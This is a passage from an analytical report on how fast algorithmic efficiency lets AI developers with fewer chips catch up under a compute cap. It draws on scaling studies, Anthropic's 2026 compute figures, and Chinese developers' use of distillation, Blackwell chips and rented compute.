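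The estimate of k comes from only twelve Llama models and varies widely between families. The estimated yearly factor is 5 for Llama 1, 4 for Llama 2 and 20 for Llama 3.1. With statistical error included, the range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. The researchers also left out models they knew were distilled from others. They assumed that methods improve equally fast at every scale because they had too little data to check.

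The central estimate suggests that if an incumbent's stock of chips were frozen, the capability of its models would rise by about 0.3 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. The best models actually improved by 0.55 units a year because their developers were also adding compute.

The values of 16 and 60 come from a December 2025 calculation that needs no scaling curve. It uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each score on the index, the analyst tracked the least training compute any model had used to reach it, and measured how fast this minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median across scores was a 16-fold fall per year, and a weighted average was 57-fold, which the analyst rounded to 60.

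The results vary widely by score. The minimum compute required fell 8.6-fold a year at a score of 20, 210-fold at 25, and almost 30,000-fold at 45. The series for 45 begins with Grok 3, a very large model from xAI. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with much less compute about a week later, too soon for training methods to have improved that much. One critic therefore objected that a few large, inefficient models, chiefly Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, account for the whole result. Their developers had made up for mediocre methods with enormous amounts of compute, so almost any later model looks like a breakthrough by comparison.

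The analyst repeated the calculation without those two models. The weighted average fell to 44, but the median stayed at 16, and the critic withdrew the claim that the models were the main cause. A related problem is that many closed models still have no reliable compute estimate. OpenAI's o1 may well have reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute. If so, the series should start lower and fall more slowly.

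Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba allow a cleaner comparison. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and did better on benchmarks with about a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute requirement falls about 40-fold a year for a single developer. But the newer model generates long reasoning before it answers, which uses so many more tokens that it costs more to run than the older, larger model.

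Later models can also learn from earlier ones' outputs, and their developers may tune them to the benchmarks. The analyst's own overall estimate was 20, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 200. An appendix to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses much the same method and gives estimates from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10. So 60 is near the top of what this evidence supports, but 3 looks too low for catching up to a level that someone else has already reached.

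### Gains that grow with scale

These estimates don't show which methods produced the gains. Gundlach and colleagues, several of whom also wrote the papers on meek models, tried to find out by retraining small models with older methods. They began with ablations, in which they removed or replaced one component and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. The components included the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters) and the way a model encodes word order. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2.

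The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, gives a predicted total factor of 21.7, but the researchers measured only 7.9 when they combined all the changes in one model.

An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, while a Transformer, the design used in nearly all current language models, uses attention. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times as much to reach the harder target of 2.5 above it.

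The advantage grows because the Transformer's loss falls faster as compute increases. Suppose the loss above the floor is a × C^(−α) for the LSTM and b × C^(−β) for the Transformer, with β larger than α. Setting the two equal gives the compute an LSTM needs to match a Transformer trained with compute C. Dividing that by C gives

gain = (a/b)^(1/α) × C^(β/α − 1)

Because β is larger than α, the gain grows with compute. If the two were equal, the last term would be 1 and the gain would be the same for everyone. Researchers call a gain that varies with compute "scale-dependent". Changes to the Transformer since 2017, by contrast, seemed to help small and large models about equally. The researchers tested this by training a "retro" Transformer without four of those changes, and its loss fell with compute at nearly the same rate as a modern one's.

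They found another scale-dependent gain in how developers divide compute between parameters and data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, and colleagues advised putting most additional compute into larger models. Two years later, DeepMind's Chinchilla paper showed that developers should increase parameters and data in equal proportion. The two methods give similar results in the range Kaplan's team tested, but their results diverge in larger runs.

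Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, the gains multiply as follows:

352 (Transformer) × 3.7 (parameters and data) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

That gain works out to about 2.1-fold a year since 2012. Ho and colleagues estimated a total gain of 22,000-fold, which is 6.5 times as large. Better data and many small improvements might explain the difference. For a training run of 10^16 FLOP, the gain over the same period may have been only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would bring over ten years.

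### What scale-dependent gains do to a chip cap

Suppose that somebody invents a design that improves on the Transformer as the Transformer improved on the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the Transformer's gain over the LSTM grew about 63% a year while the compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. At those rates, the gain grows about 2.2-fold in the roughly 1.6 years that compute takes to grow tenfold. If the new design triples the effective compute of the latecomer's 90-day run on 10,000 chips, it multiplies that of the incumbent's run on 100,000 chips by about 6.7. Measured by the compute the old design would need to match each run, the incumbent's advantage rises from 10 to 1 to about 22 to 1, even though both developers know the method and neither has added chips.

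The disadvantage is much larger for very small holders. A cluster of 16 chips does about 5 × 10^22 FLOP in 90 days, about 6,000 times less than the incumbent's stock. By the same rule, its gain would be about 20 times smaller. A drafter estimating how long a capability stays out of reach of unmonitored clusters shouldn't simply apply a rate measured on the largest models.

Scale-dependent gains also mean that some of the historical progress came from buying chips. An old method becomes more valuable as training runs get bigger, and this shows up as new progress in statistical estimates. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, whose efficiency grows 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary dense Transformers. If a cap froze training runs at one size, the 63% annual gain would disappear and efficiency would improve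 only through new inventions.

Davidson shows how to correct for this, again with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so it reports an efficiency gain of about 3.3. To measure the gain without extra compute, it would have to train a second 2026 model with only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that second model, the gain is 2.5. Using 2.5 instead of 3.3 would lengthen the catch-up time in the running example from 23 months to 30. Davidson expects the correction to be small in practice, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, before their compute has grown much.

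### How far small experiments can be trusted

The Transformers in these experiments had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters. DeepSeek-V3 uses more than a thousand times as many parameters per token as the largest of these. The factor of 352 is therefore an extrapolation over several orders of magnitude, and a small error in either exponent would change it a lot. At 2017 compute levels, the current version of the paper puts the Transformer's advantage at a factor of about 77. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* quotes 91 for the same point, apparently from an earlier version.

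Sanderson and colleagues, whose 2025 paper had suggested that the Transformer's advantage might depend on scale, estimated that advantage at a factor of 20 to 50 for runs of around 10^19 FLOP. For smaller changes, such as a newer way of encoding word order, they found a gain of about 1.7. Both groups found that the Transformer mattered far more than later refinements, but their estimates of its advantage differ by up to a factor of four.

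The test may also have been unfair to the LSTM, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues admit that better settings might narrow the gap or even change how it grows. As a precedent, they cite SGD, a simple optimiser that researchers long thought was inherently worse for Transformers than the standard one, until a later study with the right settings found very little difference.

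A critical comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, objects that the ablations covered six components but none of the methods that set DeepSeek-V3 apart, such as its many small experts, latent attention and router bias. This is a fair criticism of anyone who uses the paper to argue that progress at small scale has nearly stopped. The experiments cover methods up to 2023, and the researchers took a factor of 2 for mixture of experts from other studies instead of measuring it. But some of the methods the critic lists, especially latent attention, mostly save memory when a model is running.

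Data is probably the larger omission. Gundlach and colleagues did not test it, but judged from earlier research that better data had cut compute requirements by at most a factor of about 3. If Patel and Han's factors of 12 for data and 3.7 for model design multiply, the total is about 44 over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. That is well below even Ho and colleagues' estimate, even though it includes data. However, Patel and Han didn't count reinforcement learning or distillation, and their runs were about three million times smaller than a 90-day run on 10,000 chips.

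### At the frontier and below it

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared finished models instead of training their own. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. Their regression splits each score, expressed as log-odds, into four parts:

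log-odds of score = effect of compute + effect of release period + effect of developer + remainder

The release period captures methods that spread to everyone. The developer effect captures the "secret sauce" of the title, such as better data or engineering that only one company has. The remainder is specific to a single model. A tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, enough to raise a score from 50% to about 69%.

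To see what drives progress at the frontier, Mertens and colleagues compared the best model of the first period, Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30% to 85%, or about 2.5 in log-odds. Compute added 2.9, shared methods 0.7 and the developer's own methods 0.3, while GPT-4.5's inefficiency by OpenAI's standards subtracted 1.3. They conclude that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance differences at the frontier.

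Shared progress made training 7.5 times as efficient between early 2023 and late 2024, a gain of roughly 3.4-fold a year. But a constant yearly rate fits these data poorly. Converting the regression's coefficients gives a 7.8-fold gain by the middle period, which ended in June 2024, and no further gain after that.

Below the frontier, compute requirements fell much faster. In January 2023, the smallest model from a major developer that scored at least 15% (after a correction for guessing) took about 10^23.1 FLOP. By the end of the period, Nvidia's Minitron 4B scored slightly higher with 10^21.4 FLOP, a 50-fold reduction. With small developers included, the reduction was nearly 8,000-fold.

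These savings are real for anyone who wants such a model, but they overstate what a developer working alone could achieve. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger model and training the remainder on that model's outputs. Minitron's compute count includes only this last stage. Microsoft trained phi-4 on text written by GPT-4o, and it comes out as about 60 times as efficient as small developers. Mertens and colleagues list such "teacher models" among the possible components of secret sauce.

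DeepSeek's advantage over small developers is only 2.3, and the uncertainty is so large that DeepSeek might have no advantage. In the sample of the 61 largest models from major developers, the coefficients imply that DeepSeek got about seven times as much out of its compute as Meta, which fits the comparison of V3 with Llama 3.1 405B. They also imply that OpenAI was about four times as efficient as DeepSeek, but this depends on guesses about how much compute OpenAI used.

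### Anthropic's figures for 2026

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan came close to the opposite conclusion about the frontier. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published the pretraining loss of Anthropic's models since 2023. According to 机器之心's detailed Chinese account of the article, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. On the same day, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

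If compute explains 80% to 90% of frontier performance, it is hard to see how Anthropic could have advanced the frontier with such modest runs. The difference in dates partly explains it. The data from Mertens and colleagues end in March 2025, after two years in which the compute of the best model in the data grew about 5,000-fold. Anthropic's runs seem to have grown much less since then. Willison (2025) records the company's statement that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was not a 10^26 FLOP model and cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

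By a rough calculation, compute can explain only a small part of the later progress. At $2 per chip-hour and the working speed used so far, $30 million pays for about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A 2026 model just under 10^26 would have had about five times as much. On the capability scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a fivefold increase in compute adds about 0.27 units. Anthropic uses its own version of that scale, on which GPT-4o scores 127, GPT-4.5 137 and o3 149. Matching these models across the two scales gives about 30 points per unit, so five times the compute adds about 8 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 140.5 and Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 169.9, a difference of about 29 points. If a model at Fable 5's level stayed under 10^26 FLOP, better methods account for more than two-thirds of that difference.

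But Anthropic has not disclosed which models stayed under the limit. In a reply to backslashN, the forum user Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" is consistent with the Mythos and Fable models exceeding the limit. In that case, some versions of Opus, the next tier down, would have stayed under it.

Differences in method explain another part of the conflict. Mertens and colleagues leave out reasoning models because their data don't include the compute these models use while answering. That excludes much of the recent progress. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had the same pretraining loss, yet scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on the capability scale. When Mertens and colleagues added ten reasoning models as a check, frontier progress appeared to depend less on compute, though compute remained the largest factor.

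Their compute figures for closed models are also doubtful. They come from the website LifeArchitect.ai, which puts GPT-4.5 at 10^27.6 FLOP. At 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip, that run would take 100,000 H100-class chips more than three years, so the estimate is almost certainly far too high. If the true figure were a tenth as large, compute's contribution to the rise since Llama 2 would drop from 2.9 to 2.1, and most of GPT-4.5's supposed inefficiency would vanish. But compute would still contribute about twice as much as shared and private methods together, and the researchers got similar results without the models that had LifeArchitect.ai estimates.

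The remaining difference comes from how compute's share of progress is defined. That share depends on how much developers increased compute as well as how much it helps. They increased it enormously between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5, so it accounts for most of that gain, whereas at Anthropic it grew much less and methods account for most of the gain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which uses data up to late 2025, falls between these cases, attributing a little over half of its yearly gain of 0.55 units to methods.

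Kaplan and McCandlish are also referring to the compute used in a single training run. But Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because Anthropic needs it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. A company can therefore use a great many chips to discover a method that makes its final training runs small. In a personal remark consistent with this, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Tenobrus of METR says that gains in compute efficiency appear to be a very large part of the acceleration in AI research.

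The limit of 10^26 FLOP is encouraging for a latecomer, which could complete a run of that size in about 290 days with 10,000 chips. That is enough hardware to train some of the models that advanced the frontier in 2026, if the latecomer knew how. Kaplan expects that a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in one run. But McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If so, even competitors with plenty of chips haven't yet matched its methods.

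### Choosing a rate for a cap

The table converts the main estimates into the time a latecomer needs to reach the starting level of an incumbent with ten times its chips.

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly factor | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Public data and designs in very small runs, 2019–2025 | about 1.9 | 44 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Known innovations, extrapolated to larger runs, 2012–2023 | 2.1 | 37 months |
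| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining of published models, 2012–2023 | 2.8 | 27 months |
| Mertens and colleagues | Methods shared by all developers, 2023–2024 | about 3.4 | 23 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | All methods, in the most capable models | about 6 | 15 months |
| Cheapest model at each score | Everything that helps later models catch up, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 | 7 to 10 months |

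The rows differ mainly in how much outside help they include. Patel and Han gave their small models only public text and public designs. The last row includes models trained on the answers of larger ones. A latecomer that can buy access to the incumbent's best model, or download a published one, may progress at roughly the rates in the last row. If the incumbent keeps its models and methods to itself, the latecomer has to rely on public research and its own, and the first four rows are the better guide.

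Gundlach and colleagues find that small developers have gained least from better algorithms, while Mertens and colleagues find the largest savings in small models. Both can be true because the comparisons differ. The experiments with LSTMs and Transformers compare designs on the same data, without help from a larger model. The 50-fold and 8,000-fold savings come from finished products, whose makers could use whatever the largest developers had already released. A developer with a few hundred chips might therefore see compute requirements fall very quickly for capabilities that others have already demonstrated, but much more slowly for new ones.

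An incumbent under a cap has nobody ahead to learn from, so the last row doesn't apply to it. The estimate of 6 comes closest to its situation, but that estimate dates from years when the leaders were also adding chips, and some of the gain may have come from larger runs. Anthropic's results for 2026 suggest that progress can be fast even without much larger runs, but the company had a large and growing supply of chips for research, which a cap would have frozen.

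## How much of the Chinese catch-up came from efficiency

People often cite Chinese developers as evidence that efficiency can make up for a shortage of chips. These developers have far fewer chips than their American rivals, yet their models are only months behind. But US agencies accuse them of copying from American models, and some have used chips that American companies are barred from selling to China or have rented computing power abroad. How much credit efficiency deserves depends on how far they trail in chips and in models, and on how much this outside help contributed.

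### The gap in chips

In a December 2026 report for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, Pilz and Khan estimate that the five leading American developers have about ten times as much compute as the five leading Chinese ones, with an 80% interval of 6 to 18 times. They estimate that the US as a whole has about eight times as much as China.

Other estimates are mostly lower, partly because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and finds that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself, a ratio of about 7 to 1. It counts compute by location, so a server that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia doesn't add to China's share. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available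 to Chinese firms, wherever it is, and projects a ratio of about 6 to 1 in 2027 unless enforcement gets stricter.

AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* uses a 5-to-1 ratio of American to Chinese compute. It also says that Chinese companies reportedly spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies in 2025, and that export controls made their compute about 60% more expensive. If American companies paid the price that Chinese companies would have paid without controls, they added about 6.4 times as much compute as Chinese companies that year.

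### The lag in capability

Dan Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months in *America and China* (Freedom Frequency, Hoover Institution, November 2026), but doesn't explain how he arrived at that figure. Other estimates are shorter: the AI Futures Project expected a lag of three to six months, and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites Mozilla's estimate of four months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, forecasts that the lag could reach nine months if the US tightens its restrictions.

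Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, has reportedly given the longest estimate of the lag, 6 to 18 months, and blamed a shortage of compute. He has a reason to stress the shortage because he wants more chips, but he also has a commercial reason to play down the lag. Unlike outside analysts, he knows DeepSeek's unreleased models.

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023 (The Next Web, 2026). The new figure is based on scores from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 and ByteDance's best model 1,464. Dividing the 39-point difference by the score gives 2.7%, but this percentage means very little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. If Arena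 added 1,000 points to every score, the gap would fall to 1.6% even though the models would be no closer. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point lead means that voters prefer the American model about 56% of the time. That is a small difference, but casual users' votes may not reflect differences on long or difficult tasks.

Some Chinese developers may not be trying to close the gap on those tasks. In testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan described China as running several AI races at once and focusing more on efficiency, adoption and robots than on building the most capable general model. He attributed this partly to government priorities and partly to a shortage of compute and capital.

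### Working backwards from the lag

The gap in compute and the lag in time together imply a rate of progress in methods. Let R be the ratio of American to Chinese training compute today and T the lag in years. If both sides use the same methods and their chip stocks don't change, the annual efficiency factor g must satisfy g^T = R. With a ratio of 10, a lag of nine months gives a g of about 22, and a lag of six months gives 100. Both are much higher than most estimates of g, which are between 2 and 6. Only estimates that include every kind of outside help reach 16 to 60.

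But American stocks have not stood still. A Chinese model that matches an American model from nine months ago is competing with the smaller amount of compute that American companies had then. If h is the factor by which American training compute grows each year, the formula becomes

R = (g × h)^T

Epoch AI found that OpenAI's compute stock was growing about fourfold a year. With an h of 4, the implied g falls from 22 to 5.4 for a nine-month lag, and from 100 to 25 for a six-month lag. The result also depends on R, for which Pilz and Khan's interval of 6 to 18 gives a g between 2.7 and 12 at the same h and a nine-month lag.

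We can also calculate how much of the tenfold gap the published rates explain. The table does this for a g of 3, roughly the usual estimate for pretraining, and a g of 6, the estimate from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The last three columns multiply to 10, apart from rounding.

| Lag | Yearly gain from methods | Factor from better methods | Factor from American growth | Factor left to explain |
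|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 3 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| 9 months | 6 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| 6 months | 3 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 6 months | 6 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If the lag is nine months, ordinary progress in methods, shared by both sides, and the rapid growth of American compute are enough, or nearly enough, to explain why it is that short. If the lag is six months, Chinese developers have done two to three times better than expected from their compute. Greater Chinese efficiency could account for that, but so could distillation or uncounted chips.

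A tenfold gap and a lag of 18 months, Liang's upper figure, would instead imply a g of only 1.2, lower than any published estimate. If he is right, Chinese developers have got less from their compute than shared methods should allow, perhaps because American companies keep their best methods secret.

The least certain number in this calculation is h. OpenAI's total stock grew fourfold, but training runs may have grown more slowly, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP. If American training runs had not grown, the factor left to explain would be between about 3 and 6, and the case for a special Chinese advantage would be much stronger.

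### Chips owned and chips used in one run

R should be the ratio between single training runs. The ratio between total chip stocks is a poor substitute because a large developer's final run uses only a small part of its chips.

In *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (Unemployment Labs, November 2026), Will DePue estimated how many chips several recent Chinese training runs needed. DePue calculated each model's training compute from its active parameters and training tokens, then divided it by the speed of a Blackwell chip running at 35% of its peak. By this estimate, Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, needed 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwell chips for two to three months. MiniMax-M3 needed 500 to 600. The ranges around these figures are wide, from 1,000 to 8,000 chips for K3. For DeepSeek-V3, the same method gives 2,000 to 2,500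 Hopper chips, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed.

These clusters are small by industry standards. DePue cites a Wall Street Journal report of about 36,000 Blackwell chips going into Malaysian data centres for ByteDance's use. Kimi K3's training run would have used about a twelfth of them.

A developer with a tenth of an incumbent's chips can train a model with much more than a tenth of the incumbent's training compute, if it is willing to leave fewer chips for other uses. Suppose the incumbent puts 5,000 of its 100,000 chips into its main run and the latecomer puts in 2,500 of its 10,000, so the ratio between the runs is 2 to 1. At a g of 3 and with both chip stocks frozen, the latecomer matches the incumbent's run after about eight months, instead of the 25 months it would need if the runs differed by 10 to 1 like the stocks. It doesn't have to be unusually good at improving efficiency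 to do this.

The incumbent might respond by starting a bigger training run. The AI Futures Project gives a related reason to expect a short lag despite a fivefold gap in compute: both countries' chips are spread across many companies and across uses other than AI development.

Company-level figures can even raise the opposite question of why Chinese models aren't closer to American ones. Parrack estimated that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. With that ratio and an h of 4, methods would need to improve only 1.3-fold a year to account for a lag of nine months.

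### Distillation

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (the international name of Zhipu) extracted billions of tokens from American models in millions of requests, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. To get around American companies' regional restrictions, the six allegedly bought access through resellers known as "transfer stations" and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. China's government rejects the accusation.

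The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development, and they describe DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for V3 as misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data. If that is right, much of what looks like Chinese efficiency is American training compute left out of the reported costs.

The details support a more modest conclusion. The agencies list 12 American models that DeepSeek distilled to train V3 and R1, but at least eight of them, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Grok 4, came out after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so they can't have contributed to the original versions. The agencies may mean later updates, since DeepSeek kept improving both models. But it was the original V3 that matched Llama 3.1 405B with a tenth of the compute, and the list leaves mainly GPT-4 and GPT-4o as its possible sources.

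Moonshot AI also had little time to train Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5, though the agencies say it used a significant amount. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Moonshot AI released K3 in July. If K3's main training run took two to three months, most or all of it was over before Moonshot AI could have collected much of this data. The data could have helped in the later stages, when developers teach a model to reason, write code and use tools.

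Ten billion tokens would be 0.03% of the 33 trillion that DeepSeek used in V4-Pro's main training run, which is too few to replace ordinary pretraining data but a lot for post-training. DeepSeek tuned R1 on about 800,000 selected samples, or about 4 billion tokens if they averaged 5,000 tokens each.

Much recent progress has come from post-training, so distillation could still have helped a lot. A latecomer that copies good reasoning from a stronger model avoids many failed experiments and much of the work of collecting examples. The agencies state that distillation shortened development and lowered costs, but they don't quantify either effect. It seems possible that it multiplied effective compute by two or three, which would be enough to explain everything left over in the table. Analysts quoted by Osmonbekov consider distillation only part of the explanation, and the savings from mixture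 of experts and latent attention don't depend on it. DeepSeek published both designs, so other developers can check how much computation they save.

A cap on chip holdings would not restrict distillation. The latecomer needs no extra chips to query the incumbent's model, because the model runs on the incumbent's chips. Distillation could matter more under a cap, since it is one of the few ways to benefit from a larger stock of chips without owning it. But the latecomer would depend on the incumbent's willingness to sell access. The agencies recommend that American companies look for suspicious accounts and subtly alter the answers they give them, which would make the copied data less useful. An incumbent could also keep its best model for internal use, though it would lose customers.

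### Newer chips than the rules allow

Several Chinese companies also seem to have trained on better chips than American law allows Nvidia to sell them. US officials and journalists had accused DeepSeek and Moonshot AI of using Blackwell chips but had published no technical evidence. DePue looked for evidence in the models.

Before training, software fills a model with random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Their pattern also depends on how the chip divides the work among its processor cores. Training adjusts the numbers but leaves traces of the original pattern. When a company publishes a model's parameters, anyone can recover these traces and search for the seed and chip layout that reproduce them. Nvidia's B200 and B300 have 148 cores, the GB200 and GB300 have 152, and the H800 has 132.

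DePue found a pattern matching Blackwell chips in six models released since April 2026: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1-Pro, MiniMax-M3 and Ant Group's Ling-3.1-flash. Earlier models from the same companies matched Hopper chips. Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as K3 and may be the same model with further tuning, so the six models probably came from five separate training runs.

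A search through about six trillion combinations of seed and layout will turn up some matches by luck. DePue calculated that the best lucky match should reach about 8 sigma, a measure of how far a result stands out from random variation. The best evidence for each of the six models was between 49 and 1,385 sigma. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and DePue reproduced the patterns of V4-Flash and K3 on Blackwell chips.

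This evidence makes it very likely that the companies generated the starting values on Blackwell chips. It doesn't prove that they trained on them too, though a developer would have little reason to switch chips before training. AMD hardware in a special configuration could produce the same pattern, but DePue ruled this out for V4-Flash and considers it very unlikely for the other five. The pattern also doesn't reveal where the chips were or how the companies got access to them, so it can't show that anyone broke export controls. A Chinese company could have rented the chips legally in another country.

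Blackwell chips came too late to explain the catch-up. DeepSeek trained V3 on Hopper chips, and Moonshot AI's models still matched Hopper in January 2026, when Chinese developers were already close behind. The newest models that Unemployment Labs could test from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun also matched Hopper.

The gain from a newer chip is fairly small as well. IFP estimates that Blackwell clusters have about a 1.5-fold advantage in training, so a developer limited to Hoppers could build an equally capable cluster for about 50% more money. Developers who pay street prices for Blackwells lose that advantage. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, reports prices of up to $3.4 million per server, five to six times the American price. At the usual eight chips per server, that is about $425,000 per chip, which would put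 the 2,000 to 2,500 chips for V4-Pro at around a billion dollars. DeepSeek more likely bought in bulk for much less, or rented.

The finding also does not change how much computation DeepSeek saved. V4-Pro's 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP is calculated from its active parameters and training tokens, so it is the same on any chip. Blackwell chips would have helped DeepSeek finish the run sooner or with fewer chips.

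The number of banned chips may matter more than their quality. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If each chip needs about two kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is roughly 750,000 chips. Epoch AI attributed only 1.12 million frontier chips to China in total. Individual discoveries are much smaller. *Nvidia's Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network* (Liu) reports that the Israeli security firm Lava found 32 B300 chips linked to China Telecom's network, probably from four servers.

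Under a chip cap, undeclared chips would be violations wherever they came from, and inspectors could use DePue's method to look for them. If a company had declared only Hoppers but published a model with a Blackwell pattern, inspectors could ask the company to explain. But the method works only on published models, and a developer that knows about it could evade it by generating the starting values on a declared chip and training on hidden ones. The method would also miss undeclared chips of the same type as declared ones.

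### Computing power rented abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally use banned chips by renting access to them abroad. American rules barred the export of the best Nvidia chips to China but let non-Chinese data centre operators in permitted countries buy them and sell access to anyone, according to TechSpot. Renting became one of the main legal ways for Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, to use advanced chips. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that American officials began to map these arrangements after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.

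According to a rough forecast from 2026, ByteDance's biggest rented cluster, which the American company Oracle was building in Southeast Asia, would reach the equivalent of about 250,000 B300 chips that summer. The same forecast put all the chips China would acquire in 2026, including smuggled and domestic ones, at the equivalent of about 320,000 B300s, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000. That one rental could therefore have added more than three-quarters as much computing power as all of the country's new chips.

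In Rhodium Group's scenarios, if the US strictly enforced its controls on remote access and smuggling and withdrew the licences for the H200, the American compute advantage in 2027 would be 12 to 1 instead of 6 to 1. This implies that the measures together would remove about half of the compute otherwise available to Chinese firms.

If methods improve three- to sixfold a year and American compute grows fourfold, halving Chinese labs' compute would double R and add only about three months to their lag. A six-month lag would become nine months, the figure in Ahmed's forecast. The new rule on rented chips will test this estimate. If the rule works and the lag still barely changes over the next year or two, better methods or distillation must be contributing more to the catch-up than the table suggests.

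Whether a chip cap would stop this kind of renting depends on whose limit a rented chip counts against. If it counts against the owner's, a latecomer at its limit of 10,000 chips could legally rent another 20,000 from the incumbent. If it counts against the user's, cloud companies would have to identify their customers, including those who rent through intermediaries in other countries.

### What uncounted chips imply for a cap

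Smuggled and rented chips also affect what we can predict about a cap from the Chinese record. If Chinese models are nine months behind, American training compute grows fourfold a year, and the true gap in compute, counting those chips, is 10 to 1, then methods must be improving about 5.4-fold a year. If a cap then froze both countries' chip stocks, a latecomer with a tenth of the chips would need about 16 months to reach the incumbent's starting level.

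That lag is longer than the nine months in the record, even though the ratio and the methods are the same. Without a cap, the American models of nine months ago were trained on a much smaller stock of chips, which made them easier to match. Under a cap, the incumbent would have trained its older models on the same 100,000 chips as its newest ones, so the latecomer would have to make up the whole difference through better methods.

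If analysts have missed half of the compute that Chinese developers use, the true gap is only 5 to 1, and the same nine-month lag implies that methods improve 2.1-fold a year. At that rate, a latecomer that really had a tenth of the incumbent's chips would need about three years to reach the incumbent's starting level, more than twice as long as if the original count had been right.

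## Who can find and copy efficient methods under a cap

Every catch-up time so far is based on the assumptions that methods keep improving while chip stocks stay fixed, and that the latecomer gets the improvements. A cap could undermine both, because researchers test new methods on the chips it limits, and a company that can't buy more chips has more reason to keep a good method secret.

### How many chips a discovery takes

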